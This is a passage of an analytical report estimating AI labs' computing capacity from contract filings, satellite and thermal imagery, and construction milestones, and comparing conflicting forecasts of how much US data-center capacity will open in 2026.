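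The capacity in Anthropic's contract with SpaceX takes more work to establish. The software developer Willison (2026) reproduces the key passage of SpaceX's prospectus, which says that Anthropic "has agreed to pay us $1.25 billion per month" until May 2029. SpaceX did not state the power there. Anthropic had announced "more than 300 megawatts" two weeks earlier, and dividing $15 billion a year by 300 MW gives exactly $50 billion per GW-year. But Anthropic's announcement covered only Colossus 1, with its 220,000 GPUs. SpaceX's final prospectus described about 325,000 GPUs at both Memphis sites. If the other 105,000 are GB200s at Colossus 2, they need about 219 MW:

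$$\frac{\$15 \text{ billion}}{0.300 \text{ GW} + 0.219 \text{ GW}} \approx \$29 \text{ billion per GW-year}$$

Google pays about 66 percent more per gigawatt than Anthropic did, partly because most of Anthropic's GPUs were older. Per H100-equivalent, Google pays about 44 percent more.

The $1.25 billion figure is out of date. In its October prospectus, Anthropic described amended agreements worth up to $120.5 billion. It would pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. The new capacity is undisclosed, so these terms can't be used to check the price. The full monthly payment would buy about 1.3 GW at June's price, or 0.7 GW at $50 billion per GW-year.

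### Using more than one price

Anthropic must be paying less than $50 billion per GW-year on average. It spent $9.86 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, or $39.5 billion at a yearly rate. At $50 billion, that would rent only 0.8 GW. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic already had 1.0 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and the company has added a lot of capacity since.

Pricing short-term computing separately from the rest of the bill gives a more believable estimate. Anthropic wrote that the $5.0 billion of short-term computing "costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its multi-year contracts. At $29 to $50 billion per GW-year, that $5.0 billion would have paid for 0.4 to 0.7 GW. The other $4.86 billion, at $14 billion per GW-year, would have paid for 1.4 GW. Anthropic's capacity would then have averaged about 1.8 to 2.1 GW during the quarter.

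The $70.7 billion can be split in a similar way, with some guesswork. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculates in *Anthropic, Amended* that $45.8 billion of the slightly lower total in the previous amendment was for longer-term commitments and another $4.3 billion was conditional or cancellable. The remaining $19.7 billion is probably the SpaceX portion, because it is close to what Anthropic would owe SpaceX if it left both agreements as early as it could, in April and May 2027. At the same prices as before, the whole $70.7 billion would rent about 4 GW for a year.

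That is closer to 5 GW, the estimate based on a low price, than to 1.4 GW. If Anthropic stays with SpaceX through the summer of 2027, it will pay more than $70.7 billion and have more capacity.

### Not all of it is rent for finished capacity

The calculation also assumes that every payment buys the use of a complete, working data center, but a growing share does not. Under a program called Anthropic Direct, partners secure the land, power and buildings, and Anthropic leases chips to put in them. Forlini reports $125.2 billion of rent over five years for this program, excluding interest.

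If the rent is for complete capacity at $14 billion per GW-year, it would cover 1.8 GW. If it is only for chips, servers and networking, and just repays their purchase price, Epoch AI's $26 billion per gigawatt implies 4.8 GW. The actual capacity is probably between these figures, since the owner of the chips will want a profit. In the second case, Anthropic would have to pay separately for the buildings and electricity, and counting those payments as additional capacity would be a mistake.

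### Conditional and cancellable commitments

About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in the November 2 amendment, or 24 percent, is conditional or can be terminated. The conditions include "the counterparty's ability to secure financing, facilities, or regulatory approvals". For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda fails to lease its facility. Only $4.3 billion of the conditional money is due in the first 12 months, so the near-term estimate is much firmer than any estimate based on the full total.

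The headline value of Anthropic's contract with SpaceX was far larger than the amount Anthropic had firmly committed to pay. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) added up the monthly payments to 2029, but also reported that either side could leave on 90 days' notice. Counting the initial three months and the notice period, Anthropic was firmly committed to about six months of payments, or at most $7.5 billion. The October agreements lengthened the firm period, but notice can be given again from January and March 2027.

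SpaceX wanted that exit clause, and Elon Musk wrote in May that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's". When the Securities and Exchange Commission asked why SpaceX had not filed the contracts themselves, the company replied that it did not depend on them, because of the exit clause and because it could easily find other customers. Outsiders therefore have only summaries of the contracts. If SpaceX is right about its customers, a cancellation would move capacity from Anthropic to others without changing the world total.

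Commitments can also overlap in time. Anthropic wrote that it plans to replace short-term computing capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as the latter comes online. Adding the full $120.5 billion SpaceX commitment to the long-term contracts would then count both the temporary capacity and its replacement.

A lab may also end up with more computing capacity than it has committed to. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans its commitments around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile. If demand is higher, Anthropic will try to buy more at short notice, as it did in the third quarter.

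### One gigawatt in several filings

The money for a single data center appears in the accounts of every company in the chain. Suppose a cloud company builds 1 GW and rents it to a lab for five years at $14 billion a year:

- Equipment suppliers report orders, and later revenue, of up to $26 billion.
- The cloud company reports $38 billion of capital spending.
- The cloud company also reports a backlog of $70 billion.
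- The lab reports a purchase obligation of $70 billion.

These add up to $204 billion. An analyst who mistook that total for construction spending and divided it by $38 billion per gigawatt would estimate 5.4 GW instead of 1 GW.

Longer chains of contracts are common. Microsoft, for example, rents some of its GPU capacity from other companies. If it uses that capacity to serve Anthropic, the same GPUs could appear in the supplier's backlog, in Microsoft's lease commitments and in Anthropic's $44.9 billion minimum. Google's position in these chains is even harder to determine, because it sells computing to Anthropic while renting GPUs from SpaceX, which also rents GPUs to Anthropic.

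Counting capacity at only one point in the chain avoids counting it twice. Analysts can use the chip vendor's sales to estimate the world total and a lab's own obligations to estimate that lab's capacity. Backlogs are useful for checking either estimate, but analysts should not add them to it.

### Suppliers that finance their customers

Some of the money in these filings returns to the supplier that provided it. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a planned debt deal of about $36 billion, in which a company created for the purpose would buy Google's TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, would cover part of the lenders' loss if the chips proved to be worth less than expected. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Broadcom's notes also fund Anthropic's chip leases, with interest that compounds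 instead of requiring cash payments.

Amazon also both finances and supplies a customer, Anthropic. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors points to a credit facility in Amazon's quarterly report that becomes available to Anthropic as Amazon delivers computing capacity. SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to help finance SpaceX's purchases of Nvidia chips.

A supplier's orders and a lab's obligations are not independent evidence of demand when the supplier's lending supports both. Chips financed this way still provide real capacity once they are running. Anthropic also warns investors that if its suppliers' financing is no longer available, "contracted capacity may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered".

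### Spending that runs ahead of capacity

Even firm spending can precede working chips by several quarters. A company pays for land, substations and building work first, and usually receives the chips, which make up most of the cost, near the end. SpaceX's $7.72 billion in the first quarter of 2026 would pay for 0.2 GW, but some of it probably went into buildings that opened later. During rapid growth, dividing spending by cost per gigawatt will therefore overestimate running capacity. Debt and leases can cause an underestimate, because the owner may still be paying for a data center years after it opens.

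Anthropic Direct deliberately separates data-center commitments from chip commitments. Anthropic secures data-center capacity early but delays committing to chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain", so some of its obligations cover buildings for which it has not yet chosen the chips.

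## Predicting when a data center will open

A lab's computing capacity next summer depends largely on when particular buildings start running. Developers have reasons to announce optimistic opening dates, so analysts check those dates against visible progress on the site.

Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, shows why the check is useful. In October 2024 the developer Khazna said its 100 MW data center there would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. In April 2025 it announced that the "steel structures" were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared this claim with an image taken less than three weeks earlier, which showed that builders had not finished the foundations. The steel frame was only nearing completion around August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". The April announcement also moved completion of the first phase to December 2026,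 which fits the images much better.

### From construction milestones to an opening date

In the milestone method, an analyst uses successive images to date the visible stages of construction: cleared land, first structures, a roof, and finally the cooling units and substation. The analyst then estimates a range of completion dates from how long earlier projects took to finish after reaching the same stage.

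Suppose that similar buildings took between 9 and 20 months from first structures to completion, with a median of 13. If the first structures appear in January 2026, completion would fall between October 2026 and September 2027, with a median date of February 2027. An announced opening in July 2026 would not be believable.

SynMax applies this method to its weekly images. *Beyond Completion* (SynMax, 2025) defines completion as four weeks without large physical changes after substantial building work. In one case from SynMax (2026), builders cleared the land in September 2025 and put up the first structures in March 2026. The announced opening date was June 30, less than four months later. The shell was still under construction in late April, and SynMax judged the date unrealistic.

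Predictions need to be based on recent build times. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) reviews 138 US projects due to open in 2025 and finds that the earliest and median build times had both fallen by five months. An analyst who used the older times would predict delays at sites that were on schedule. SynMax's median excludes extreme delays and unusually fast projects, such as the tents where Meta installed GPUs before its permanent buildings were ready.

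Epoch AI uses a simpler rule. It assumes that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is complete, unless cooling or power equipment is still missing. That wait was too short at OpenAI's Abilene site. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* shows a complete roof on Building 4 by September 26, 2025, so the rule alone would have predicted a start in late February 2026. Oracle, which owns the chips, indicated that only about two buildings' worth of capacity was operating on April 22, almost seven months after the roof was complete. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* adjusts the rule for two buildings at Amazon's Indiana campus, adding four months because the cooling units beside them were unfinished.

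When construction at a site has barely started, the analysts have little evidence besides how long other sites took. Those sites took a median of 2 to 2.5 years to go from land clearing to 1 GW, which would suggest that a SoftBank site in Milam County, Texas, will reach 1 GW in about January 2028. Epoch AI chose December 2028 instead, partly because delays are more likely than speedups.

### Finished buildings that are not running

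After the roof goes on, workers still have to install the racks, connect the network, and test the power and cooling. Much of this work can't be seen from above, which misled analysts about the Abilene site. On April 17, 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated that four buildings there were operating with 0.6 GW of facility power. Six days later, after a statement from Oracle, Epoch AI halved the estimate to 0.3 GW and moved the site's expected completion from the third quarter to the fourth. Buildings 3 and 4 had looked complete in a March image, although fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the two buildings already running.

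The exact opening date of Buildings 3 and 4 is still unclear. Epoch AI estimates late May. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* says they were not yet online in June, citing a press release from the developer, Crusoe. Building permits had listed March as the completion date.

A data center's building may be finished before its power supply is. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes rows of tents in Ohio that looked complete in August 2026 but were not yet connected to new gas power plants.

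Missing cooling equipment is easier to see. Core Scientific, which builds data centers for the cloud company CoreWeave, had planned to begin delivering capacity at Denton, Texas, and other sites by mid-2025. It later promised CoreWeave 250 MW by the end of that year, and blamed delays on permits, design changes and weather. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, show an image of Denton from October 29, 2025, with several buildings that had no chillers at all. The authors, who work at SemiAnalysis, concluded that Core Scientific would miss the deadline, and say that they warned clients promptly. With two months left, that was a fairly safe prediction. (They also expect the lack of a gas pipeline to delay Oracle's New Mexico site to 2029.)

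Nebius, another cloud company, had a similar problem at its campus in Vineland, New Jersey. In March 2025 the developer, DataOne, aimed to deliver 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year. The shell went up very quickly, but the mechanical and electrical work took much longer. In September a DataOne executive said delivery was imminent, but images showed workers installing only enough rooftop chillers for 25 MW. They were still installing the rest in mid-December. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the 50 MW building was complete in January or February 2026, and note that 10 to 11 months is still very fast for the industry.

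### What thermal imaging adds

A data center releases its heat outdoors, so a drone with a thermal camera can show whether a finished building is operating. SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research* argues that this heat is better evidence of operation than a grid connection, since a building may have power before its chips start running.

At Vineland, the thermal evidence conflicts with the other sources. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) reports that the first building's cooling equipment was uniformly cold during a drone flight on March 9, 2026. The market-data firm IIR Energy had listed the building as operating since October 2025. Knuhtsen and colleagues also estimate, from the installed chillers, that the first 25 MW was delivered in about October, and they say roughly that much was energized in December. These accounts are consistent if DataOne had handed over the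 building but Nebius had not yet started using the chips. The flight is better evidence of whether the chips were running in March, but it cannot show whether they had run earlier.

A single drone flight records only one moment. Cleanview cites a report by *The Information* that Abilene went offline for days at a time during its first winter, so a flight on one of those days might have shown a working data center as cold. Warm equipment can also be misleading. SynMax calls it definitive proof of active computing, but also expects partial heat while operators test a building before handover.

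Thermal images also reveal data centers that open early. SynMax's *Drone Imagery Confirms Helios 1 DC01 at Afton Is Operational* (2026) reports that a 200 MW hall in Texas was running on July 31, 2026. SynMax had estimated that it would open in early October, and IIR Energy had listed November 30. The hall was a converted Bitcoin mine that already had structures and a power connection, so the build times of ordinary data centers did not apply. The owner, Galaxy Digital, had brought the hall online in early July, so in this case the company's own account was more accurate than either forecast.

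Infrared video of Meta's Prometheus site from August 31, 2026, showed bright roof vents on four of the six tents beside one gas plant. It also suggested that turbines accounting for 139 MW of the plant's 200 MW capacity were operating. The similar shares of tents (67 percent) and turbine capacity (69 percent) support Epoch AI's conclusion that four tents were running and two were not.

Such checks are still rare. SynMax schedules one or two thermal flights a week. At two a week, visiting all 886 campuses it tracks would take more than eight years.

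### SynMax's test of its own forecasts

SynMax has published a test of how well the milestone method predicts delays. It used its forecasts as they stood on September 8, 2025, for 168 projects totaling 11 GW that IIR Energy expected to open by June 30, 2026. Only 5.5 GW of that capacity arrived on time. The test compares each project's announced date with SynMax's range:

| Announced date | Projects | Capacity | SynMax right, by project | SynMax right, by capacity | Average shift |
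|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the earliest date | 12 | 2.2 GW | 92% | 99% | 282 days |
| Between the earliest and median dates | 39 | 3.3 GW | 79% | 79% | 106 days |
| Before the median date | 100 | 7.5 GW | 66% | 69% | 192 days |

SynMax does not define a correct prediction, but its discussion implies that it means a project missed its announced date.

Projects with an announced opening date before SynMax's earliest date were almost always delayed. Of the 12 projects in this group, 11 slipped, accounting for 99 percent of its 2.2 GW. The only exception was a 30 MW facility. With so few projects, the method's true success rate could plausibly be as low as about 60 percent.

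Half of the listed capacity slipped, so someone who predicted a delay for every project would have been right for 50 percent of it. The other results should be compared with that baseline, and the 69 percent for projects announced before the median is a modest improvement on it.

The table implies a better result that SynMax does not report. Projects with announced dates before the median account for 5.2 GW of the delayed capacity, which leaves only about 0.3 GW of delays among the other 3.5 GW on the list. Predicting delays for the first group and on-time openings for the rest would have been correct for 8.4 of the 11 GW, or 76 percent. This assumes that SynMax defined lateness the same way throughout, which its description does not make clear.

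SynMax's text is also inconsistent with its table. The text puts accuracy at the median near 50 percent, "exactly as probability theory predicts", while the table gives 66 to 69 percent. The table's figures are easier to defend. If a project's announced date falls exactly on an accurate median, the project has a 50 percent chance of missing that date. Projects with announced dates before the median should miss them more often, so a reasonably good forecast would produce 66 to 69 percent.

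The table's groups don't add up, either. It lists 12 projects before the earliest date and 39 between the earliest and median dates, for a total of 51, but counts 100 before the median. The table's unexplained note "within 90 days" may account for the difference. SynMax was right about 24 of the other 49 projects, or 49 percent, so these may be the text's "coin-flip zone".

The whole test also calls for caution because SynMax sells these forecasts, graded them itself, and published results for only one starting date. It judged the outcomes by reported startup dates, which vendors typically give only to the nearest quarter, and the average shift of 106 days in the middle group is little more than one quarter. SynMax's own drone flights at Vineland and Helios also suggest that listed dates and statuses can be wrong by months. One strength of the comparison is that it uses forecasts made before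 the outcomes were known. Independently graded results for several starting dates would be much more convincing.

The total on the September list was nearly right, even though only half of that capacity opened on time. About 10 GW opened by June 2026, compared with the 11 GW expected, but 5.3 GW of what opened came from projects that weren't on the list. (Adding the 5.5 GW that opened on time gives 10.8 GW, a discrepancy that SynMax doesn't explain.) Few data centers go from bare land to operation in nine months, so many of the unlisted projects were probably already under construction in September. The delays and omissions nearly cancel out in an estimate of national capacity, but they still matter to someone who wants to know whether a particular lab will get its building.

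SynMax has since changed its forecast to also account for delays after land clearing and for how often each owner cancels projects, according to the company's *You Asked for Our Recipe. Here It Is*.

### Epoch AI's dates for five gigawatt sites

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast the months in which five sites would pass 1 GW of facility power. Its current site records give IT power, so scoring the forecasts requires multiplying by peak PUE. New Carlisle, Amazon's Indiana campus, had 910 MW of IT power from March 23, 2026. With the default peak PUE of 1.2 for Amazon:

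$$910 \text{ MW} \times 1.2 = 1{,}092 \text{ MW}$$

The campus had only 626 MW of IT power in January, or about 751 MW of facility power, so it missed the forecast by about two months. The same method gives these results for all five sites:

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Date on current evidence | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | January 2026 | March 2026 | 2 months |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | February 2026 | By mid-June 2026 | Up to 4 months |
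| Fayetteville (Microsoft) | March 2026 | Not expected at its planned size | None can be given |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | January to July 2027, projected | 8 to 14 months |
| Abilene (OpenAI) | July 2026 | November or December 2026, estimated | 4 to 5 months |

None of the five sites reached 1 GW in the forecast month, and all the forecasts were too early. Some looked only a few months ahead. Epoch AI published the New Carlisle date about two months in advance, and the campus took about twice that long. The broader prediction that all five would probably pass 1 GW in 2026 did better, since two have done so and a third is likely to.

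Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists the site's capacity as below 1 GW in April and well above it on June 15, so the site could have crossed 1 GW at any time in between.

The forecast for Fayetteville was wrong mainly about size. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimates that the last two of the site's four buildings started running in June, bringing it to its projected final capacity of 636 MW of IT power. That means 763 to 890 MW of facility power, for a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4. However, the original forecast had only called the site "borderline 1 GW". Two more buildings are under construction on the campus, but Epoch AI does not know whether Microsoft will use them.

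Prometheus also has a wide range because Meta's site mixes its own buildings with rented ones. At a peak PUE of 1.4 it would pass 1 GW when one more building opens in January 2027, but at 1.2 it would need two further buildings, the last due in July.

This scoring relies heavily on Epoch AI's own later estimates, though there is some outside evidence. Cleanview also estimates from satellite images that New Carlisle passed 1 GW in March. At Abilene, an Oracle executive said on September 10 that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings. At Epoch AI's figure of 147 MW of facility power per building, six buildings total 882 MW. The site therefore had not reached 1 GW in July and needed a seventh building to do so.

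Epoch AI estimates that Abilene's last two buildings started running on November 1, but nobody has confirmed this. Epoch reasoned that Building 8 looked in March roughly as Building 3 had in September, and that Building 3 took seven more months to open. Epoch now dates Building 3's opening to late May, which makes the wait eight months. The same reasoning would then put Building 8's opening in late November, or in December if Cleanview is right that Building 3 was not yet running in June.

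Users of the database can easily miss this kind of uncertainty, because a forecast becomes the current figure once its date arrives. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, an automatic list of changes to the database, records Abilene's rise from 618 to 824 MW of IT power on November 1 as "buildout progress". The same thing appears to have happened to Prometheus, which Epoch AI's ranking now lists at 676 MW, the capacity its record had projected for November 30. Confirmed changes can also take time to appear. Oracle announced two buildings on September 10, but the database did not include them until October 28.

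## Why forecasts of US capacity for 2026 disagreed

In April 2026, news outlets reported that half of the data centers planned for the United States that year would be delayed or canceled. In June, SemiAnalysis replied that its own year-end forecast had hardly changed in six months. Both claims can be true of the same construction sites because the forecasters were counting different things.

### How the dispute unfolded

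The "half" was originally a global figure. In February, Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) described a report on the world's large data centers by Sightline Climate, a market intelligence firm. Sightline Climate (2026) counted about 140 projects due in 2026, with a total capacity of at least 16 GW. Only about 5 GW was under construction. The other 11 GW had only been announced, and construction typically takes 12 to 18 months. Sightline concluded that 30 to 50 percent of the total was unlikely to open by the end of the year.

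That conclusion is milder than the construction figures suggest. If only the 5 GW already under construction could open in time, 69 percent would be late. Sightline must have expected at least 3 GW of the capacity that had only been announced to open in time too, perhaps because some projects can be built quickly or because its record of construction starts was incomplete.

On April 1, Bloomberg published Sightline's figures for the US. Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled* (2026) gives them as about 12 GW due in 2026, with about a third of that, or 4 GW, under construction. SemiAnalysis quotes Bloomberg's construction figure as 5 GW, which is also Sightline's figure for construction worldwide. Headlines soon mentioned cancellations as well as delays, but Sightline had recorded only nine canceled projects, according to Latitude Media's *Up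 to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026).

The Financial Times reported, using SynMax's satellite images, that about 40 percent of AI data center sites were likely to be more than three months late. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026) gives the example of a ten-building, 1.4 GW campus for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, due in the second half of 2026. By early April, builders had cleared six plots and started work on one. SynMax thought one building might open by December but considered 2027 more realistic. OpenAI and Oracle said the work was on schedule.

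Knuhtsen and colleagues published SemiAnalysis's reply on June 18. Over six months, the company's year-end forecast for North America had changed by about 1 percent for data centers that hyperscalers build themselves, and by less than 5 percent for colocation, where the owner rents space to others. A week later, *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) gave SemiAnalysis's forecast that the US would add 21 GW in 2026, rising to 84 GW a year by 2030. In July, SynMax's *2026 Won't Deliver 21 GW of Data Centers. It Will Deliver 14–16* (2026) disputed the 2026 figure, but noted that SynMax's data partner, IIR Energy, also had a figure of 21 GW.

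| Estimate for 2026 | Area | Sites counted | Type of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline, February: 16 GW due | World | Over 50 MW, announced since January 2024 | Unclear |
| Sightline via Bloomberg, April: 12 GW due | US | Probably the same criteria | Unclear |
| SemiAnalysis, June: 21 GW to open | US | Projects it considers credible | Facility power |
| SynMax, July: 14 to 16 GW to open | US | Sites it checks by satellite | Unclear |

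### The same sites, two answers

Suppose two firms track the same 20 GW of projects. Firm A lists recent announcements with a 2026 opening date. Firm B looks for evidence of progress at each site, whatever its age.

| Projects | Capacity | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced recently, under construction | 6 GW | On time | On time |
| Announced recently, no work begun | 6 GW | Delayed | Expected in 2028 all along |
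| Announced years ago, under construction | 8 GW | Not on the list | On time |
| Result | 20 GW | 6 of 12 GW delayed | Forecast of 14 GW, unchanged |

Firm A reports that half of the planned capacity is delayed, while Firm B reports no change, and both are right. If another 0.5 GW slipped into 2027, Firm A's delayed share would rise to 54 percent, while Firm B's forecast would fall by less than 4 percent. The US would still add 13.5 GW in 2026, more than the total capacity on Firm A's list.

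SemiAnalysis explains the dispute in much the same way, but it also accuses the sources behind the headlines of taking announcements at face value. That is unfair to Sightline, whose report warned that 11 of its 16 GW had only been announced. The two firms agree that most of these announced projects will not open in 2026, but Sightline calls them delayed, while SemiAnalysis never expected them to open that year.

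### Which projects are on the list

According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, it can take more than four years to get from buying land to opening a data center. Many sites that open in 2026 are therefore too old for Sightline's list, which has a cutoff of January 2024. The excluded sites are often the ones furthest along.

Latitude Media describes Sightline's 16 GW as nearly triple what was built in 2025, which implies about 6 GW worldwide that year. The *North America Data Center Report* (2026) from JLL, a real-estate services company, counts 9 GW completed in North America alone. If the 6 GW came from Sightline's own list, the list missed at least a third of the capacity that opened in 2025.

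SynMax has a different problem: its list of projects may be incomplete. Its *Vulcan Holiday Update* says that the company monitors over 95 percent of the capacity listed by IIR, but that doesn't show how complete IIR's list is. In July, SynMax argued that the 21 GW figure could only be right if SynMax was missing projects, and said it saw no evidence of that. But its own back-test is some evidence that it misses projects, since about half of the capacity that opened came from projects that weren't on its list.

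A list can also give one project far too much weight. Cloudburst, a developer in San Marcos, Texas, announced a 1.2 GW site but planned to open only 50 MW of it in 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues found public estimates that counted all 1.2 GW in 2026. Anyone using those estimates would overstate the delayed capacity by a factor of 24.

SemiAnalysis generally treats a project as past the riskiest stage once the developer has at least two, and preferably all three, of land, a defined source of power, and permits. The rule is sensible, but outsiders can't check how SemiAnalysis applies it because the project list is part of the model it sells.

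### "Under construction", "late" and "online"

SemiAnalysis says two hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction, and presents this as proof that Sightline's figure was far too low. The two figures may not be comparable, because Sightline's 5 GW covers only capacity due in 2026 and SemiAnalysis does not say whether its figure excludes buildings due later.

Counts that include later years are much higher. *Data center demand exceeds expectations as H1 2026 absorption hits record* (Steele, 2026) reports that JLL counted 66 GW under construction in North America in mid-2026, up from 35 GW six months earlier. SynMax counts just under 35 GW of projects with land cleared since April 2025 and calls this the ceiling for everything built from 2025 to 2027. JLL's total includes Canada and buildings that will open after 2027, which accounts for some of the difference. But SynMax's ceiling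 may also be too low, since developers could easily have cleared land before April 2025 for a site that opens in 2026.

The 40 percent in the Financial Times is a share of sites that are late, which is not the same as the share that will miss the year. A building that slips from March to June still opens in 2026. If due dates were spread evenly over the year and every late site slipped by exactly three months, only a quarter of the late sites would move into 2027:

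$$0.40 \times 0.25 = 0.10$$

With a six-month delay, the share would be 20 percent. Projects delayed from 2025 would open in 2026 and offset some of the loss.

"Online" can mean that a whole campus is running or only one building. The newsletter Where's Your Ed At, which is very skeptical of the AI boom, points out that Amazon called its Indiana campus "fully operational" in October 2025, when seven of 30 planned buildings were running. The newsletter also questions Microsoft's claim to have added about 1 GW in each of two consecutive quarters, because it could find only about 342 MW at the company's two Fairwater sites. Microsoft's claim could still be true, since the newsletter relied partly on permits for backup generators, which often understate a large site's power, and Microsoft also rents capacity elsewhere. Microsoft did not answer the newsletter's question about whether "added" meant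 capacity that was already earning revenue.

SemiAnalysis and SynMax probably disagree about which buildings will open. SynMax reached its forecast of 14 to 16 GW by removing projects from SemiAnalysis's 21 GW, so it evidently treats the two forecasts as measuring the same thing. The gap would be similar if SynMax were counting only IT power, because SemiAnalysis's figure is gross power demand, meaning facility power, and corresponds to 15 to 17.5 GW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4.

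### Texas's 410 GW queue

Requests for grid connections are an even poorer guide to what will open. In April 2026, ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, was assessing more than 410 GW of requests from large customers, with over 87 percent of that capacity for data centers. Texas's record peak demand is about 85 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues regard 311 GW of the queue as "phantom" data centers that nobody is likely to build.

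Developers can apply for grid connections at several sites for little money, even if they plan to build on only one. A Texas law, Senate Bill 6, sets a minimum study fee of $100,000. For a 1 GW request, that minimum is $100 per megawatt, while constructing the data center costs roughly $12 million per megawatt. The law also requires developers to document that they control the site, which probably deters speculative applications more than the fee does. SemiAnalysis says speculative filings slowed after the law introduced these requirements.

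Data centers account for about 357 GW of the queue. Removing the 311 GW that SemiAnalysis considers phantom projects would leave about 46 GW, more than half of the state's record peak. Others can't check the 311 GW figure because SemiAnalysis does not publish its verdict on each request. The remaining projects may take many years.

Texas is now trying to sort large requests by studying them in groups, under a process called Batch Zero that took effect in July. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) found no evidence as of November that the process had helped. SemiAnalysis put the national queue at over half a terawatt in December 2025 and over a terawatt by June, but its forecast for 2026 barely changed in that time.

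### What the forecasters sell, and their best arguments

Sightline renamed itself Currence in June 2026 and launched a product that scores how credible data-center projects are. Its newsletter, CTVC, announced the launch in *The IPO boom is back, baby!*, claiming that roughly half of announced US capacity will never be built. This is a much stronger claim than a delay past December, and it helps to sell the product. In late July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) was still reporting the company's older figures of 16 GW due and 5 GW under construction, which Sightline had first published five months earlier.

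Sightline's best evidence is that 26 percent of the 110 projects it expected to open in 2025 were late. Its analyst Olivia Wang told Latitude Media that developers had planned those projects before the current shortages of labor and equipment, so the 2026 projects would probably do worse. Large transformers, for example, can now take up to five years to arrive, compared with 24 to 30 months before 2020.

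SynMax profits from doubt about announced opening dates because, in *The WPI Online Date Is Live*, it offers its own forecasts to anyone whose investing, trading or planning depends on when a site opens. In July, with less than six months of the year left, SynMax could point out that about 2 GW of the 21 GW expected for 2026 was on uncleared land.

SynMax's other deduction is less secure. It removed several more gigawatts because those projects would have to finish before their median predicted dates, which it called statistically unlikely. They are unlikely to all finish early, but some probably will, and some projects that SynMax kept in its total will probably be late. A range of only 2 GW therefore looks too narrow.

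SemiAnalysis also has a product to sell, and it advertises that product throughout its June reply. It still makes a good case that cancellations of announced projects have little effect on 2026 capacity. Most of the canceled projects had no equipment on order and no grid connection, so they would not have opened that year.

SemiAnalysis is less convincing when it treats a stable forecast as an accurate one. SynMax says it has also kept its forecast unchanged since January, and the two forecasts can't both be right. SemiAnalysis also cites its prediction that CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power by the end of 2026. This matches CoreWeave's own guidance, but that guidance is also a forecast, so the match doesn't yet show that the prediction was correct.

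The small revisions may also be larger than they look, because SemiAnalysis appears to give them as percentages of all capacity standing at the end of the year rather than of that year's additions. JLL counted 19 GW of leased capacity at the end of 2025. If another 11 GW were due in 2026, the total would be 30 GW, and a 5 percent cut would remove 1.5 GW, or 14 percent of the year's additions.

### What has opened so far

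No complete national count for 2026 is available yet. The closest figure is about 10 GW, from SynMax's back-test, which covered early September 2025 to the end of June 2026. If the openings were spread evenly, a little over 6 GW opened in the first half of 2026. Another 8 to 10 GW would then have to open in the second half to match SynMax's forecast, or about 15 GW to match SemiAnalysis's.

By that count, the lower forecast has been closer so far, but SynMax produced both the forecast and the count, and the count is probably incomplete. Steele reports that builders completed more than 2 GW in Dallas-Fort Worth and 1.7 GW in Austin and San Antonio in the first half of the year. These two areas would account for about 60 percent of SynMax's implied total, although Texas has only about a quarter of North America's existing and planned capacity, according to JLL. SynMax may therefore have missed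 capacity that opened elsewhere.

The popular reading of Sightline's figures has been the least accurate. It implied that only half of 12 GW, or 6 GW, would open in all of 2026, but about that much had probably opened by the end of June.

JLL's most prominent number is 25 GW of "absorption" in the first half of 2026. Absorption measures the space that customers take up, and many of them are signing for buildings due in 2028, so the number does not settle the disagreement. Existing buildings could not have supplied 25 GW, since JLL counted 39 GW in North America at the end of 2025 and only 1 percent of that was vacant.

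JLL's next year-end total should provide a better test. If its definitions stay the same, SynMax's forecast implies a total of roughly 53 to 55 GW and SemiAnalysis's about 60 GW, not counting any additions in Canada. Totals also vary by source, and Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports another real-estate company's mid-2026 figure as only 10.9 GW because it covers just the primary markets.

An estimate based on projected chip volumes falls between the two forecasts. Asianet Newsable's *Data centre demand far outpaces supply amid AI acceleration* reports that the investment bank Jefferies expected AI data centers in North America to need nearly 19 GW in 2026. If this is the power needed by the year's new chips, they could fill more buildings than SynMax expects. But the estimate does not show whether those buildings will be ready.

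### The same dispute over 2027

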